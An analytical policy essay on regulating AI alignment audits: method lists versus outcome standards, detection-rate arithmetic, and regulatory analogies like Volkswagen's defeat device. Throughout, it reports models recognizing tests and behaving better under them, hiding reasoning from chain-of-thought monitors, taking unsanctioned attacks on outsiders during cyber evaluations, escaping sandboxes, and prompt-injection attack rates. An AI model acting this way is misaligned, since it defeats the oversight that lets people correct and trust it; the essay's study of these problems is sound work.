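When the methods share a blind spot, going from three methods to six gains only about four percentage points. After the first few methods, whether a new one can detect what the others miss matters more than how well it performs on average.

Red-teaming and honeypots probably miss some of the same problems, since both judge how a model behaves in staged situations, and a model that recognizes the staging can pass both. Interpretability sweeps and searches of the training data rely on different evidence. A rule meant to ensure variety would therefore be better if it required different kinds of evidence rather than a certain number of methods. Even then, relying on a single investigator to interpret all the results can create a shared weakness. Agents in *AuditBench* often overlooked good evidence their own tools had produced.

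Bowman proposes testing directly for shared blind spots. A red team that knows every defense would try to build a misaligned model that gets past all of them and then takes a staged harmful action. Success would reveal a gap, but Bowman counts failure as only indirect evidence of safety, because many other possible misaligned models would remain untested.

On a fixed budget, using more methods also leaves less effort for each. Suppose a developer can afford to run one method well enough to find half of all flaws. If it splits that budget between two methods and each finds only 30 percent, the two together find 51 percent if their failures are independent, and less if their failures are positively correlated. A rule that required six methods but didn't specify search effort could easily lead developers to run all six poorly.

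The case for variety is stronger when a developer retrains a model until it passes. Bowman warns that each round creates some selection pressure for models that evade the tests, so the one that finally passes may be one of them. He thinks a developer with a full set of excellent defenses might repeat the cycle thousands of times without much harm, but one with only two or three could be unlucky and get such a model after a handful of rounds.

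Repeated failure is also a bad sign in itself. Suppose an audit finds 80 percent of hidden goals and raises no false alarms. If one model in ten has a hidden goal, only about 2 percent of the models that pass will have one. If nine training attempts in ten produce a model with a hidden goal, then out of 100 attempts the audit passes 18 of those models and 10 sound ones, so 64 percent of the models that pass have a hidden goal. A regulator who sees only the final pass can't tell these situations apart, which is a good reason to require developers to report failed audits too.

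### What the people who build audits have asked for

Samuel Marks, a lead author on *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, told VentureBeat in March 2025 that it was "a little too early" to require alignment audits. He added that developers should seriously consider them that year as "at least being industry best practice, if not a requirement". He was speaking about audits in general, not any particular method.

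The assurance Marks described would come mainly from skilled people. A developer would give its model to the people best at finding hidden goals, and their failure to find one would be some evidence that the model had none. Access also mattered in the auditing game he helped run, where the one team that failed was the only one without the model's weights and samples of its training data. This evidence supports a rule guaranteeing auditors white-box access more than one specifying which tool they must use.

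Bowman presents his bumpers as a strategy for developers, though he says it may work only if competition and regulation leave them enough time. OpenAI's September 2026 call for compulsory safety documentation goes further but leaves the choice of methods to the developer. A statute that named specific auditing tools would go beyond all three proposals.

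## Can an outcome standard for alignment be written and checked?

A legislator who sets an outcome standard would not have to choose tools. Three possible standards apply to the model: a ceiling on incidents after release, a required score on a fixed set of tests, and a limit on risk that the developer must defend in a safety case. A fourth applies to the audit and sets the share of planted flaws that the developer's auditors must find. A legislator could write any of them in a sentence, but an inspector would struggle to check the first three.

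### A ceiling on incidents

Such a rule could require a developer to withdraw any model that causes more than three serious incidents in a year. Ordinary use produces far more evidence than an audit can, without staged tests. But like any penalty imposed after the fact, a limit on incidents works better for frequent, recoverable failures than for rare catastrophes.

The regulator would have to decide what counts as one incident. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing its hacking ability. AISI gave the episode a single incident number, but its figures, quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*, list 19 such actions by agents in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Mythos 5 would meet a ceiling of three incidents if the regulator counted the episode once,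 but not if it counted each action.

It is also unclear whether a ceiling should cover this case. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, so the developer could argue that the tester caused the incident.

Even with an agreed definition, the count depends on how thoroughly someone searches. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked in a letter whether the company could affirm that these were the only ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth, from January, which the first scan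 had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no others as severe.

Under a ceiling of three, Anthropic would have complied in July but breached the limit by September, because it kept looking and found more. A competitor that never searched its transcripts would have had a perfect record. The ceiling would therefore need a separate rule on how thoroughly developers must monitor their models, which would have to name methods or set a minimum effort.

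A limit on total incidents is also stricter for widely used models. A model with ten incidents in ten million uses has a tenth of the incident rate of a model with one incident in 100,000 uses, but only the first would exceed a limit of three. A limit on incidents per use fixes this, but lets a developer lower its rate by adding millions of trivial uses.

### A score on a fixed test suite

After the July incident, AISI built a test suite of the kind a regulator might adopt. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues ran eight recent models through the suite's 100 simulated scenarios, which measure whether a model given a cybersecurity challenge will attack parties unconnected with the challenge. AISI also used simulations to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*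 (AISI, 2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. A regulator could turn such results into a standard by setting a maximum rate for such behaviour.

A model that fails in a share p of cases has a (1 − p)^n chance of passing n independent tests without a failure. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that a perfect score can't rule out with 95 percent confidence. For large n, that rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

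| Clean tests | Failure rate could be as high as | Failures in ten million similar uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 2,300 | 0.13% | 13,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

The second row shows the size of Anthropic's audit of Mythos Preview. Even if every session had been clean, the result would have been compatible with 13,000 failures in ten million similar uses. The sample standard in the first section, no more than one concealed-goal failure in 100,000 tasks, would take 300,000 clean tests to verify. If the model failed one test, the developer would need about 474,000 tests in total.

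A test this strict would also reject many acceptable models. A model that fails once in 200,000 tasks fails half as often as the standard allows, but it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 300,000 tests without a failure. A regulator could reduce wrongful rejections by running more tests and allowing a few failures, but this would cost more.

These bounds depend on assumptions that are doubtful for alignment audits, the first being that the tests are independent. Anthropic's 2,300 sessions came from about 1,150 scenario descriptions, each used twice. If both sessions from a description always had the same result, there would be only about 1,150 independent tests, and the bound would double to 0.26 percent, or 26,000 failures in ten million uses. Many descriptions probably also resemble one another, which would raise the bound further.

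The calculation also assumes that the judge notices every failure. If it misses half of them, the bound again doubles.

The most doubtful assumption is that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Auditors design scenarios to tempt the model, so its failure rate in real use could be far below the bound. But if the model recognizes 90 percent of the sessions as tests and behaves well in those regardless of how it would behave in real use, only 230 of the 2,300 sessions are informative, and the bound rises to 1.3 percent.

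### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen's diesel cars show how a product can pass a test by detecting it. US regulators limited the nitrogen oxides a car could emit and checked compliance by running the car through a fixed driving cycle on rollers in a laboratory. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesels with software that used the steering, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect when a test was under way. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during tests and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

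Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment, and published their results in 2014. Volkswagen admitted the deception to American regulators the following year. Regulators kept the emission limits and changed the testing. Since 2017, for example, the European Union has required new types of car to pass a road test as well as a laboratory one. So the scandal is a stronger argument against fixed, predictable tests than against outcome standards in general.

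Alignment is harder to check in this way. Exhaust gas can be measured as well on a road as in a laboratory, but someone watching an AI model in ordinary use still has to tell misbehavior from a mistake. Volkswagen's engineers also wrote their software deliberately, whereas a model might learn to behave better under test without anyone intending it, if its training rewarded good behavior mainly in situations that look like tests.

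AISI has already had trouble with this. When Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident with simulated tools, Claude Opus 5.5 never carried out the attack, so it would have passed on a simple score. But their reading of the transcripts suggested that it did better than earlier Claude models partly because it suspected an alignment test. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay results because it recognized the simulation too often for them to trust its behavior.

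Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model says it thinks the situation is simulated. A scoring rule could likewise count every failure but discount passes in which the model suspected a test. This would make the score fairer, but a model that often suspects tests might have too few valid passes to be judged.

### What the Mythos 5 release audit had predicted

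The July incident lets us compare a release audit with what happened soon afterward. Anthropic published its system card for Mythos 5 on June 9, seven weeks before AISI identified the incident, and rated the overall alignment risk as low. In behavioral tests, the model did about as well as Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than Mythos Preview. But Anthropic warned that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its activations suggested it knew these actions were transgressive. Anthropic also found significant evaluation awareness, which the model did not always state.

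So the audit had identified the general type of failure. The "low" rating also still held in a narrow sense, since it referred to catastrophic risk and AISI found that the incident caused no real-world harm. But the card's executive summary contained no estimate of how often the model would act against outsiders, or in what kind of task.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 percent. With so few runs, the true rate for that challenge could be anywhere from about 11 to 35 percent. At 21 percent, ten runs of the challenge would have had about a 90 percent chance of revealing the problem. For a failure this common, testing the right kind of scenario matters more in an audit than running thousands of sessions.

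This is a serious problem for any standard based on a single score. If a model fails in a fifth of its attempts at one kind of task, its developer could still run 2,300 clean sessions on other kinds, truthfully report a failure rate below 0.13 percent, and release it. The reported rate would apply only to tasks like those in the audit. AISI's challenge was unusual because the model had internet access and its safeguards were off. However, Anthropic also supplies Mythos 5 to trusted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted, so an audit would need to cover similar conditions.

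Whether a model passes can also depend on the form of the test. In the simulated replays, six of the seven models often said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, yet went ahead with it when they resumed the task. A model could therefore pass a test made up of questions but fail one made up of tasks. The wording of the question also affected the result. When Järviniemi and colleagues simply asked whether the person affected was real, only three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

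### An argued bound on risk

A safety case lets the developer combine different kinds of evidence instead of relying on a single score. The most detailed public example is *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a pilot meant as practice for future obligations. It examined nine ways Claude Opus 4 might help cause a later catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of future models or putting back doors in code. It supported its conclusion that the risk was very low with three general claims: the model was unreliable at long, complex tasks; it could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks; and it was unlikely to have stable, dangerous goals.

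Bowman and colleagues called the document a risk report rather than a safety case because they were describing the level of risk they believed existed, not arguing that they had reached a predetermined level. For such a report to serve as an outcome standard, someone would have to set a limit in advance and decide whether the argument showed that the risk was within it.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low but found weaknesses in the reasoning. For example, Anthropic argued that deception would require visible reasoning, so it took the absence of deceptive reasoning in the model's written thoughts as evidence that the model had no dangerous goals. METR replied that a model might recognize a test, or hold back a bad motive, almost by instinct, without writing anything down.

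Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to have a dangerous goal, hide it, and carry out a complex plan, and the developer estimates the probability of each at 10 percent. If the three are independent, the risk is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. But if a model with a dangerous goal would always manage to hide it, the risk is 0.1 × 1 × 0.1, or one in 100. An inspector therefore has to judge how far the developer's claims depend on each other, as well as whether each is plausible.

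METR's review also shows how much an outside reviewer may have to take on trust. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not pushed the model to make its written reasoning look harmless. Anthropic first answered that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The exchange improved the argument, but it also showed that Anthropic's first answer about its own training had been too confident.

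METR could not directly verify some of the other information, including Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective compute used for the new model. It had planned to interview employees to check the company's answers but had completed only one interview by the time it published. A developer that wanted to mislead its reviewer would have had a fair chance of succeeding. The review took ten weeks and covered a model already in use, so a rule that required such a review before release would have to allow for that time or set a narrower scope.

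Later reports address some of these gaps. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a separate claim that the model could not undermine its own alignment assessment, with a discussion of evaluation awareness. Outside reviewers can also reject a developer's case. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models automating research and development was very low. That section covered a different risk from sabotage, but a regulator would also need to be willing to reject a poorly supported case.

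In its latest risk report, published on August 14, 2026, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report divides misalignment into types, such as known or unknown and pervasive or limited to certain contexts, and gives a separate argument for how likely each is to cause harm. Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. If that claim is wrong, the lack of evidence of hidden misalignment is much less reassuring.

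The report's dates also limit what it could establish. It covers the period to July 15, about two weeks before AISI identified the Mythos 5 incident, and Anthropic had not reviewed the transcripts of that incident when it published the report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an outside review of the report. Zvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so.

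The incident investigation then cast doubt on a common part of such arguments, the claim that monitors would catch misbehavior. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

A rating of "low" also gives an inspector no clear limit to enforce. If a rule allowed only "very low" risk, Anthropic's August rating would put the company in breach, but another developer with the same evidence could call its risk "very low" and comply. A number would look more precise, but the developer would still have to derive it from similar judgments. An outsider could write the assessment instead. METR did this for several companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, under agreements that gave the companies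 no right to approve publication. However, METR says it didn't design this pilot to provide robust accountability.

### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand's building code shows what can happen when a rule states a goal in words that inspectors can't easily apply. The Building Act of 1991 replaced detailed local requirements with a national code based on performance. Outside walls, for example, had to keep out water that could cause "undue dampness" or damage. Builders could follow an official solution deemed to comply, or persuade the local council or a private certifier that another design would comply too.

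Over the next decade, builders put up thousands of houses with flat, plaster-like cladding fixed directly to the timber frame, often with small eaves or none. Water that got behind the cladding could not drain easily, and the frames rotted. In 2009, PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that the problem affected about 42,000 homes and would cost NZ$11.3 billion.

The wording of the goal was only one cause. The detailed part of the rules was also at fault, because a change to timber standards in the 1990s had allowed untreated framing, which rots faster. But the people approving unfamiliar designs had no agreed way to predict whether a wall would leak over many years, and the walls failed years after they were approved. Private certifiers also competed for builders' business, which gave them a reason not to be too strict.

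New Zealand kept its performance-based code but added much more detail on how to meet it. Officials introduced a scoring system for features that raise the risk of leaks, such as a lack of eaves. The official solution required a drained cavity behind the cladding of riskier walls, though builders could still propose alternatives.

An alignment rule that prohibited "unreasonable risk", as New York's original bill did, would put an AI inspector in much the same position as the New Zealand building certifiers. She would have to predict whether an unfamiliar product was safe enough to approve, with no agreed test. She would also have fewer known failures to learn from, because a model's hidden goal might never become visible, whereas a leaking wall eventually shows damp.

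### A required detection rate

A standard for the audit is easier for an inspector to check than a standard for the model, because the inspector can compare the auditors' findings with an answer key and doesn't have to predict how a new model will behave.

The arithmetic is similar to that for clean tests. If an audit detects a share d of flaws, its chance of finding all k of k independent flaws is d^k. Setting d^k to 5 percent and solving for d gives 0.05^(1/k), the lowest detection rate consistent with a perfect result at 95 percent confidence.

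| Planted flaws found | Detection rate is at least |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 37% |
| 14 of 14 | 81% |
| 29 of 29 | 90% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |

When Anthropic's auditor identified all three overt saboteurs, for example, the result was still consistent with an audit that would miss most such models. But a regulator could reach useful confidence with a manageable number of models. The sample rule in the first section required auditors to find at least 80 percent of flaws and raise false alarms on no more than 5 percent of sound models. A team could show that it met the detection requirement by finding 14 of 14 flaws, or 21 of 22. To show that it met the false-alarm limit, it would have to clear 59 of 59 sound models.

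The smallest such exam would have 73 models. In the saboteur test, one person judged five models in two hours. At that pace, he would need about 29 hours to judge all 73, plus the computing for the automated sessions. Building 14 convincing flawed models would take skilled work, but the exam would still be far more practical than running 300,000 realistic tasks and judging each one correctly.

Independence is a problem here too, because *AuditBench* has 56 models but only 14 planted behaviors. A team that found the flaw in all 56 would have shown a detection rate of at least 95 percent if the models were 56 independent tests. If the four versions of each behavior were equally easy to find, there would be only 14 independent tests, and the bound would fall to 81 percent. The versions differ in difficulty, so the right figure is probably somewhere in between.

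The larger uncertainty is whether planted flaws resemble natural ones. In its review of the pilot report, METR argued that Anthropic might be overstating the value of its successful auditing games. The planted behavior was broad, common and easy to trigger, so it was unsurprising that auditors found it, especially with access to the training data. The games provided little evidence about subtle or rare misalignment. Nobody knows how detection rates for planted and natural flaws compare, but if natural flaws were half as easy to find, an audit that detected 80 percent of planted flaws would detect only 40 percent of natural ones.

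Regulators could reduce this uncertainty by using real failures. METR recommended that Anthropic test its monitors against incidents people had already identified, and the same idea would work for audits. Developers could keep early versions of models that turned out to behave recklessly, and regulators could include them in the exam without labels. Nobody would have planted the flaws in these models, though there would be few such models and auditors might recognize a famous one.

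Auditors who know they are being tested may also try harder than usual. A regulator could address this by mixing planted models into a team's ordinary work, so that the auditors can't tell which model is awaiting release. The developer would have to help, because convincing planted models would need to be built from its new model.

### Do outcome standards reward better methods?

The main argument for outcome standards is that they give developers a reason to improve. In 1970, the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut emissions by about 90 percent without telling them which device to use. The companies protested that they couldn't do it in time, and Congress and regulators delayed some of the limits. But most new American cars had catalytic converters by the 1975 model year. A rule that named the best equipment of 1970 would have given carmakers much less reason to develop the converters.

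The same argument applies to auditing methods. Pooling many agents' findings tripled Anthropic's success rate, but a developer would get no extra credit for doing this under a rule that simply required "an automated investigator". The improvement would count immediately under a required detection rate, and legislators wouldn't have to understand why it worked.

But developers also have a reason to do anything else that improves the measured result. A ceiling on incidents can reward a company for searching its transcripts less. A fixed test score can reward training that makes a model better at recognizing tests, even if nobody intends it, and a safety case requirement can reward persuasive writing. A required detection rate can lead auditors to specialize in the kinds of flaw that the regulator tends to plant, though the regulator can respond by planting different ones.

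## Do fixed lists of methods go out of date?

Opponents of naming methods in a rule usually say that the list will go out of date. They could mean that the listed methods will stop working, that better methods will appear and developers will get no credit for using them, or that the list will slow the search for better methods. These claims need different evidence and have different consequences. A list that only leaves out newer methods can still be a useful minimum, but one that slows the search for them could leave the public worse protected than no list.

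### Methods that stop working

The clearest measurement comes from a related problem, prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. Anthropic tests its models against Shade, an automated attacker made by the security company Gray Swan. Shade makes 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. In September 2026, Anthropic published results for the existing version of Shade and for a newer one that Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models could reason before acting and Anthropic's extra filter against prompt injection was off.

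| Model | Older attacker | Newer attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% |

If a rule had capped the attack success rate at 10 percent, all four models would have passed with the older attacker and failed with the newer one. The ranking also changed, because Opus 5 looked more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1 in the older test and much less robust in the newer one. Anthropic considers the newer attacker harsher than anything likely in real use, and every successful attack on Fable 5.1 hit an older model that takes over when a safety filter triggers. Still, both columns come from a tool with the same name and the same 40 scenarios, so a rule that named the tool would not have determined which result counted.

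A procedure can also stop working as intended when the product changes. Gray Swan had labeled some of its earlier runs "without thinking", meaning that the model acted without first writing out its reasoning. Newer Claude models reason by default, so they had been reasoning in those runs. Gray Swan noticed the mislabeling and Anthropic corrected the figures, but a developer following a written protocol exactly could easily have made the same mistake.

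For alignment audits, the most important method in decline is reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) called this a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AISI helped write the paper, so a legislator who listed the method that summer would have had strong expert support.

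In March 2026, OpenAI reported that the models it tested were surprisingly bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, which was good news for monitoring that reasoning. They got worse at it with more post-training, the later stages of training that include reinforcement learning. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had found that reinforcement learning can increase this control, and that models that are better at predicting text can do more reasoning without writing it down. Differences in the models and training may explain some of the contrast with the March results. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

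AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a similar decline, based on the institute's own pre-release tests of models. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the institute says that some properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than it anticipated. It had warned of such erosion only in May.

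Reading a model's reasoning is still worthwhile because it catches models that write down what they are doing. But finding nothing suspicious there now supports a weaker conclusion than it did in 2025. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects to one of Anthropic's assessments because monitors that read the reasoning miss anything the model doesn't write down. An inspector working from a fixed list of methods would have no reason to give a clean result less weight.

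Staged tests seem to be losing value too. Anthropic uses interpretability tools to estimate how often a model internally treats a situation as a test and lets that shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the estimates, which are 32 percent of audit transcripts for Opus 5 in July, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 36 percent for Opus 5.5 in September, and 43 percent for Mythos 5.2 in November. If those transcripts were uninformative about real use, 1,000 audit transcripts would have included 680 informative ones in July and 570 in November. The real loss could be quite different. As cheema complains, Anthropic's wording is confusing, and its card for Mythos 5.2 includes little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behavior.

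This loss has been gradual so far, but it may not stay that way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. If they do, a method that worked on one model could fail on the next.

### Eighteen months of Anthropic's audits

The claim that better methods will appear is easier to check, because Anthropic's system cards list the methods used in each audit. The card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, is a convenient starting point. The newest model is Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on November 9. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, goes through that model's card section by section. Fable and Mythos models with the same number share a card.

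| Part of the assessment | Opus 4, May 2025 | Later cards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated red-teaming | Specially trained versions of Claude questioned and attacked the model | About 1,150 scenarios for Mythos Preview (April 2026), about 2,000 for Opus 5.5 (September) | Rebuilt |
| Interpretability | Preliminary work | Large-scale search of training transcripts for Mythos Preview; white-box sections for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 | Rebuilt |
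| Staged opportunities to misbehave | Invented dramas, including a chance to blackmail an engineer | 163 scenarios that continue real work sessions for Opus 5 (July) | Rebuilt |
| Review of training data | Yes | A section on tasks that rewarded cheating for Mythos 5.1 (September) | Expanded |
| Monitoring of pilot use | Yes | Automated monitoring for Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1 | Expanded |
| Unstated awareness of being tested | Not reported | Descriptions of activations for Mythos Preview; reported for Mythos 5 (June); a score for each transcript for Mythos 5.2 | Entered, then rebuilt |
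| Alignment review before wide internal use | Not reported | 24-hour review, first held for Mythos Preview | Entered |
| Direct test of adherence to Claude's constitution | Not reported | New for Mythos Preview; among the measures for Sonnet 5 (June); no heading for Mythos 5.1 | Entered, then lost its heading |
| Control over written reasoning | Not reported | Headings for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 | Entered |

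Some of these changes came faster than a legislature could normally amend a law. On September 1, Anthropic listed very long tasks and impossible tasks among the gaps in its automated audit. Three weeks later, on September 22, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) said that Anthropic's alignment testing now covered both, along with scenarios modeled on real incidents, "though it still has limits". The same day, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reported roughly 2,000 scenarios, almost twice as many as Anthropic used in April.

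Failures prompted several of the additions. Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators, not its own tests, caught the recent incidents in which its models went beyond their limits in cybersecurity evaluations. It added measures of sandbox escapes to its audit in September. According to Mowshowitz, the card for Mythos 5.2 has a section on whether the model publishes harmful content to public package registries, where programmers download shared code. Few people writing a list in 2025 would have thought to include that.

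If a legislator had written the methods in the Opus 4 card into law in May 2025, the law would have listed fixed sets of prompts, interviews with the model, automated red-teaming, interpretability, comparisons between stages of training, a review of the training data, monitoring of pilot use, and tests by an outside group. The names on that list would have stayed mostly current, since Anthropic's summary of its methods for Mythos 5.1, sixteen months later, includes most of them.

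But a developer could satisfy that list today with the tools of May 2025. It would not have to measure whether the model recognizes tests without saying so, check the model before its staff used it widely, or find out how well the model controls its written reasoning. A more detailed list would have prevented weak compliance in 2025, but the details that make a named method hard to fake are mostly the ones that go out of date, so the list would have aged much faster. If it had specified the scenarios or the investigator model, Anthropic would now have to run the old audit beside the new one at every release.

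Anthropic's freedom to change its audit has also had a downside. At least five tests had their own headings in the Mythos Preview card but have none in the Mythos 5.1 card. They covered whether the model follows its constitution, refuses to help with safety research, hides encoded content in its reasoning, can keep a secret password, and goes along with false premises. A missing heading doesn't prove that Anthropic stopped testing, and it may have folded some of these tests into the automated audit.

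The suppression of test awareness is a more worrying case. Anthropic's April experiment on Mythos Preview produced the kind of estimate that Cheema found largely missing in November, when measured awareness was higher. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was hiding a bad result, but a developer that is free to add methods is also free to drop them. A fixed list would have kept the experiment in place. Because the measure was rebuilt, the April figures for test awareness also can't be compared with the November ones.

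OpenAI's and Google's methods are harder to follow over time than Anthropic's because their cards contain less information. Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5* called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" next to Anthropic's. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5* described Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro as a brief overview that often named a test but withheld the result.

OpenAI's publications suggest that it uses a different mix of methods. Its paper *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced tests of how much a model's reasoning reveals, and its card for GPT-6 Astra reports a decline in monitorability compared with earlier models. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes that finding and says that OpenAI uses no other white-box technique, though the company is investing in alternatives. A list based on OpenAI's practice would therefore have relied heavily on a method that has since become less effective,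 while one based on Anthropic's would have required OpenAI to build tools it apparently doesn't use.

### How a list could slow the search

A fixed list could hold back better methods because laws take time to amend. Until the law changes, developers have to keep running the listed methods, even if they are no longer the best use of the money.

Suppose a developer has $10 million for an audit, and the listed methods cost $8 million in total, with one of them costing $3 million. Researchers then publish a new method that costs the same as that one and finds everything it does, and more. A developer free to choose would replace the old method with the new one and still spend $8 million. If the list still requires the old method, using both would bring the total to $11 million, which is over budget, so the developer may well not use the new one. Researchers who expect this have less reason to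 develop such a method.

Money already spent on compliance makes the list harder to change. After a few years, developers have software and trained staff for the listed methods, and contractors make a living from them. These people know the subject best, so the regulator will ask their advice about amendments, and many of them would lose money if the list changed.

The list also gives developers some legal protection. After an accident, a developer that followed the list can say that it did what the law required. American courts usually treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care, though not as a complete defense. A developer that had replaced a listed method with a better one would have to convince a court that the new method was better, even though it had failed to prevent the accident.

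These are all reasons for a developer to stop at the list, but a developer may have other reasons to continue. Anthropic wrote in the Mythos Preview card that without further progress its current methods "could easily be inadequate" for significantly more advanced systems. A company that believes this would presumably keep looking for better methods under any rule. The incentive to stop should have the most effect on developers that care less, the ones for which a legislator most wants a minimum.

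### Animal tests and expiring passwords

US drug law named a method for 60 years. In 1962 Congress required companies to report "preclinical tests (including tests on animals)" before they tried a new drug on people. Those words stayed in the statute until December 2022, when the FDA Modernization Act 2.0 replaced them with "nonclinical tests". The Act's definition of that term still includes animal tests but adds cell-based tests, computer models and organ chips, which are small devices lined with living cells to imitate part of an organ.

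For most of those sixty years, there was no good substitute for animals. Researchers at Harvard described the best-known early organ chip, a model of the lung, in 2010. One of the largest tests of the technology came out in December 2022, the month the law changed. In that study of 27 drugs, liver chips flagged 87 percent of the toxic ones. The law therefore changed about 12 years after the technology showed promise, but almost as soon as there was strong evidence for it.

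Someone who blames the law can answer that companies had little reason to pay for such evidence while they expected to run the animal tests anyway. The dates are consistent with both explanations. After Congress amended the statute, the Food and Drug Administration's regulations still referred to animal studies, so members of Congress introduced another bill to make the agency rewrite them.

Passwords are a better example of a listed method that experts had turned against. Many organizations made staff choose a new password every few months, partly on the advice of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. But people tend to change their old password in small, predictable ways. In 2010, researchers at the University of North Carolina showed that someone who knew an old password could guess its replacement within five tries for 17 percent of accounts.

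In June 2017 NIST advised organizations to require password changes only when there was evidence of a breach, not on a schedule. The payment card industry's security standard, which binds businesses that handle card payments, continued to require a new password every 90 days. A version published in March 2022 offered an alternative, but the old version remained valid until March 2024, nearly seven years after NIST changed its advice.

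The delay arose because NIST could correct its own guide but not the other rulebooks that had copied the practice. A security manager also risked nothing by keeping the 90-day change, but could fail an inspection by following NIST. The same could happen with a list of audit methods if insurers, large customers or other governments copied it into their own requirements.

### Do the alternatives age better?

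Rules that don't name methods usually set a result instead, but a fixed score can go out of date faster than a list of methods. In July 2026, Anthropic introduced an updated test of how well a model can run a covert influence campaign on simulated social media. On September 1, less than six weeks later, it reported that a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training had scored 29.5 out of 32 in one scenario and 28.5 in the other. Anthropic concluded that the test appeared saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish levels of ability. It classed the result as inconclusive and began work on a replacement, so a law that had specified the test in July would have needed a new one by autumn.

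Scores also lose their meaning when developers train on the test or something close to it. Anthropic says its alignment evaluations don't share prompts, tools or detailed scenario designs with its training, except where it states otherwise. That separation would be hard to maintain if the official test were public. A required detection rate should last longer, as long as the regulator keeps replacing the flawed models.

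Some methods have lasted. SHADE-Arena and MASK, a test of honesty, both appear in Anthropic's April and September 2026 cards. Reviewing training data and monitoring pilot use go back to the Opus 4 card. Experts still read hundreds of transcripts by hand for Mythos 5.1. The auditing profession has kept its two methods from 1939 for much the same reason: they direct the auditor to a source of evidence, such as the customer or the warehouse, and leave room for better ways of using it. A requirement to examine the training data will probably stay current longer than one that names a program for doing so.

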